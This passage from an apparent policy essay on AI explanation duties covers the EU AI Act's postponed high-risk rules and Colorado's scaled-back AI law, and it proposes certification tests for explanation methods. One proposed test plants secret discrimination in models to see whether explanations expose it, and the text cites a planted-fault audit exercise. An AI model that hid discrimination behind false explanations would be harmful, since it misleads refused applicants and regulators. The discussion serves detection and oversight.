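This resembles a disclosure duty that ends when explanation methods are ready, and critics soon pointed out a weakness. Nemko Digital's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposes Key AI Act GDPR Reforms* reports that a study presented to a European Parliament committee warned of uncertainty if the criteria for readiness were not transparent and predictable. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that the Commission could move the deadlines again whenever it judged that companies lacked the necessary support.

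Parliament and the member states rejected the mechanism. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* records that on 7 May 2026 negotiators agreed on fixed dates instead. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that these dates hold whether or not the standards are ready. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will probably hear the same arguments for another postponement.

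They will also have taught companies to expect a postponement. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the original deadline. It gave sixteen more months to companies that had done nothing, after others had already spent money preparing on time.

The postponement may never end for some systems. Orrick explains that a system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore buy a credit model in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged and stay outside the duties for as long as it used the model. A temporary arrangement should also set a final date for existing systems.

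### How Colorado settled for less

Colorado's 2024 law would have given people the principal reasons for a decision to refuse them. The governor signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. Its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Less than three weeks later the governor signed the replacement, so the 2024 law never took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026). The 2024 law's sponsor, who also sponsored the replacement, told CBS News that he was maybe "a little bit ahead" of his time.

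The delays gave opponents more time to argue against the law. Because no applicant had received a statement of reasons under it, supporters could not show that the statements helped people or cost businesses less than expected.

The replacement also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Older laws against discrimination still apply, and the Colorado General Assembly voided most contract terms that would let a developer or deployer shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But a rejected tenant who wants to sue under the older laws will not receive the reasons for her rejection, which might have led her to evidence.

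Businesses are now contesting the lighter law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that obligations under the attorney general's rules start at least twelve months after he publishes the final rules. The attorney general has kept the date of 1 January 2027, but has said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and wants it written into the rules. The argument in 2024 was over what people should learn about their refusals, but by October 2026 it was partly over when they would start to receive a much thinner notice.

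The lighter law has not yet taken effect, so it is too early to call it permanent, but nothing in it requires the legislature to reconsider whether people should get reasons. Only one subsection expires, on 1 January 2030. It gives businesses sixty days to fix a violation and requires the attorney general to report each January, from 2028, on enforcement actions and the time he allowed for corrections. Legislators will therefore get two of these reports, and neither has to cover whether people who were refused understood their notices.

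On the day the governor signed the statute, he also signed a law requiring state agencies to review their rules every five years, which he praised for streamlining regulation. A review can be used to cut a duty as easily as to strengthen it, so the clause requiring the review should state the question reviewers must answer.

### How to write a duty that can end

The most important choice is what happens if nobody acts. A temporary disclosure duty should continue until a named body finds that explanations can replace it. If the duty expired on a fixed date, deployers could get rid of it by delaying the review. The Commission's original idea had the opposite default, and the duties would have been delayed if no decision was made.

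That body should be able to run deployers' models, hire testers and publish what it finds. It could be a data protection authority or a financial regulator, with technical staff paid from a fee on deployers. It should not be a ministry responsible for attracting AI investment, because that ministry would be under pressure to certify methods early. It would need more staff than the 0.4 of a full-time position that Colorado budgeted for its whole statute.

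The body should judge one class of system at a time, because a method that works for decision trees may fail for language models. The conditions below are illustrative, and no legislature or standards body has adopted the numbers in them.

| Condition | Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A reviewer picks 600 refusals at random and reruns the model with the changes that each explanation describes | At most 6 explanations are false |
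| Stability | She generates each explanation ten times, including after trivial changes to the record | The main reason stays the same in at least 570 of the 600 cases |
| Resistance to manipulation | A hired team builds 40 models and makes 20 of them discriminate secretly; other experts judge them from their explanations | The experts identify at least 19 of the 20 and wrongly accuse at most 2 of the rest |
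| Comprehension | Of 1,600 people similar to applicants, half get the explanation and half get the published rules | The explanation group predicts at least 80 percent of results correctly and is less than five percentage points behind the other group |

A legislator should know how many false explanations each pass mark would allow. If a method passes when a reviewer finds six or fewer false explanations among 600, a method with 2 percent false explanations would pass only about 4 percent of the time. A method with 0.5 percent would pass about 97 percent of the time. At a bank with 20,000 refusals a year, it would still mislead about 100 people, who need a way to complain.

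The manipulation test has a precedent in an exercise Amodei describes, in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In the proposed test, the experts should see only the explanations, because otherwise they might find the discrimination by running the models. With 20 discriminating models, a method that exposes four out of five on average would still have about a 7 percent chance of passing this part, which is one reason to repeat the tests.

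A method should have to pass all four tests, because a stable explanation can be false and applicants may understand a false explanation perfectly. The comprehension test compares the explanation with the published rules because those rules are what applicants would lose.

A clause based on these conditions might read:

> Deployers must publish their criteria and weights until the Authority certifies that explanations for their class of system have met every condition in the Schedule in two consecutive annual tests. The Authority must publish its first results by 1 March 2030. If it publishes no results, the deployers' duty continues. If a certified class later fails a condition, the duty applies again after 90 days. The duties to publish error rates and reasons for choosing a rule, and to give reviewers access, do not expire.

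The clause allows the disclosure duty to return because explanation methods can get worse. Anthropic's newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a test passed in 2030 might mean little for models released in 2032.

The annual tests should also measure how well disclosure is working in the meantime. If the Authority checks a random sample of a bank's refusals and finds that people are getting only 11 percent of the wrong ones reversed, it should not have to wait for better explanation methods before it acts. The law could set a minimum reversal rate for wrong refusals, perhaps half, and let the Authority stop the bank from refusing people by software alone until the bank reaches it.
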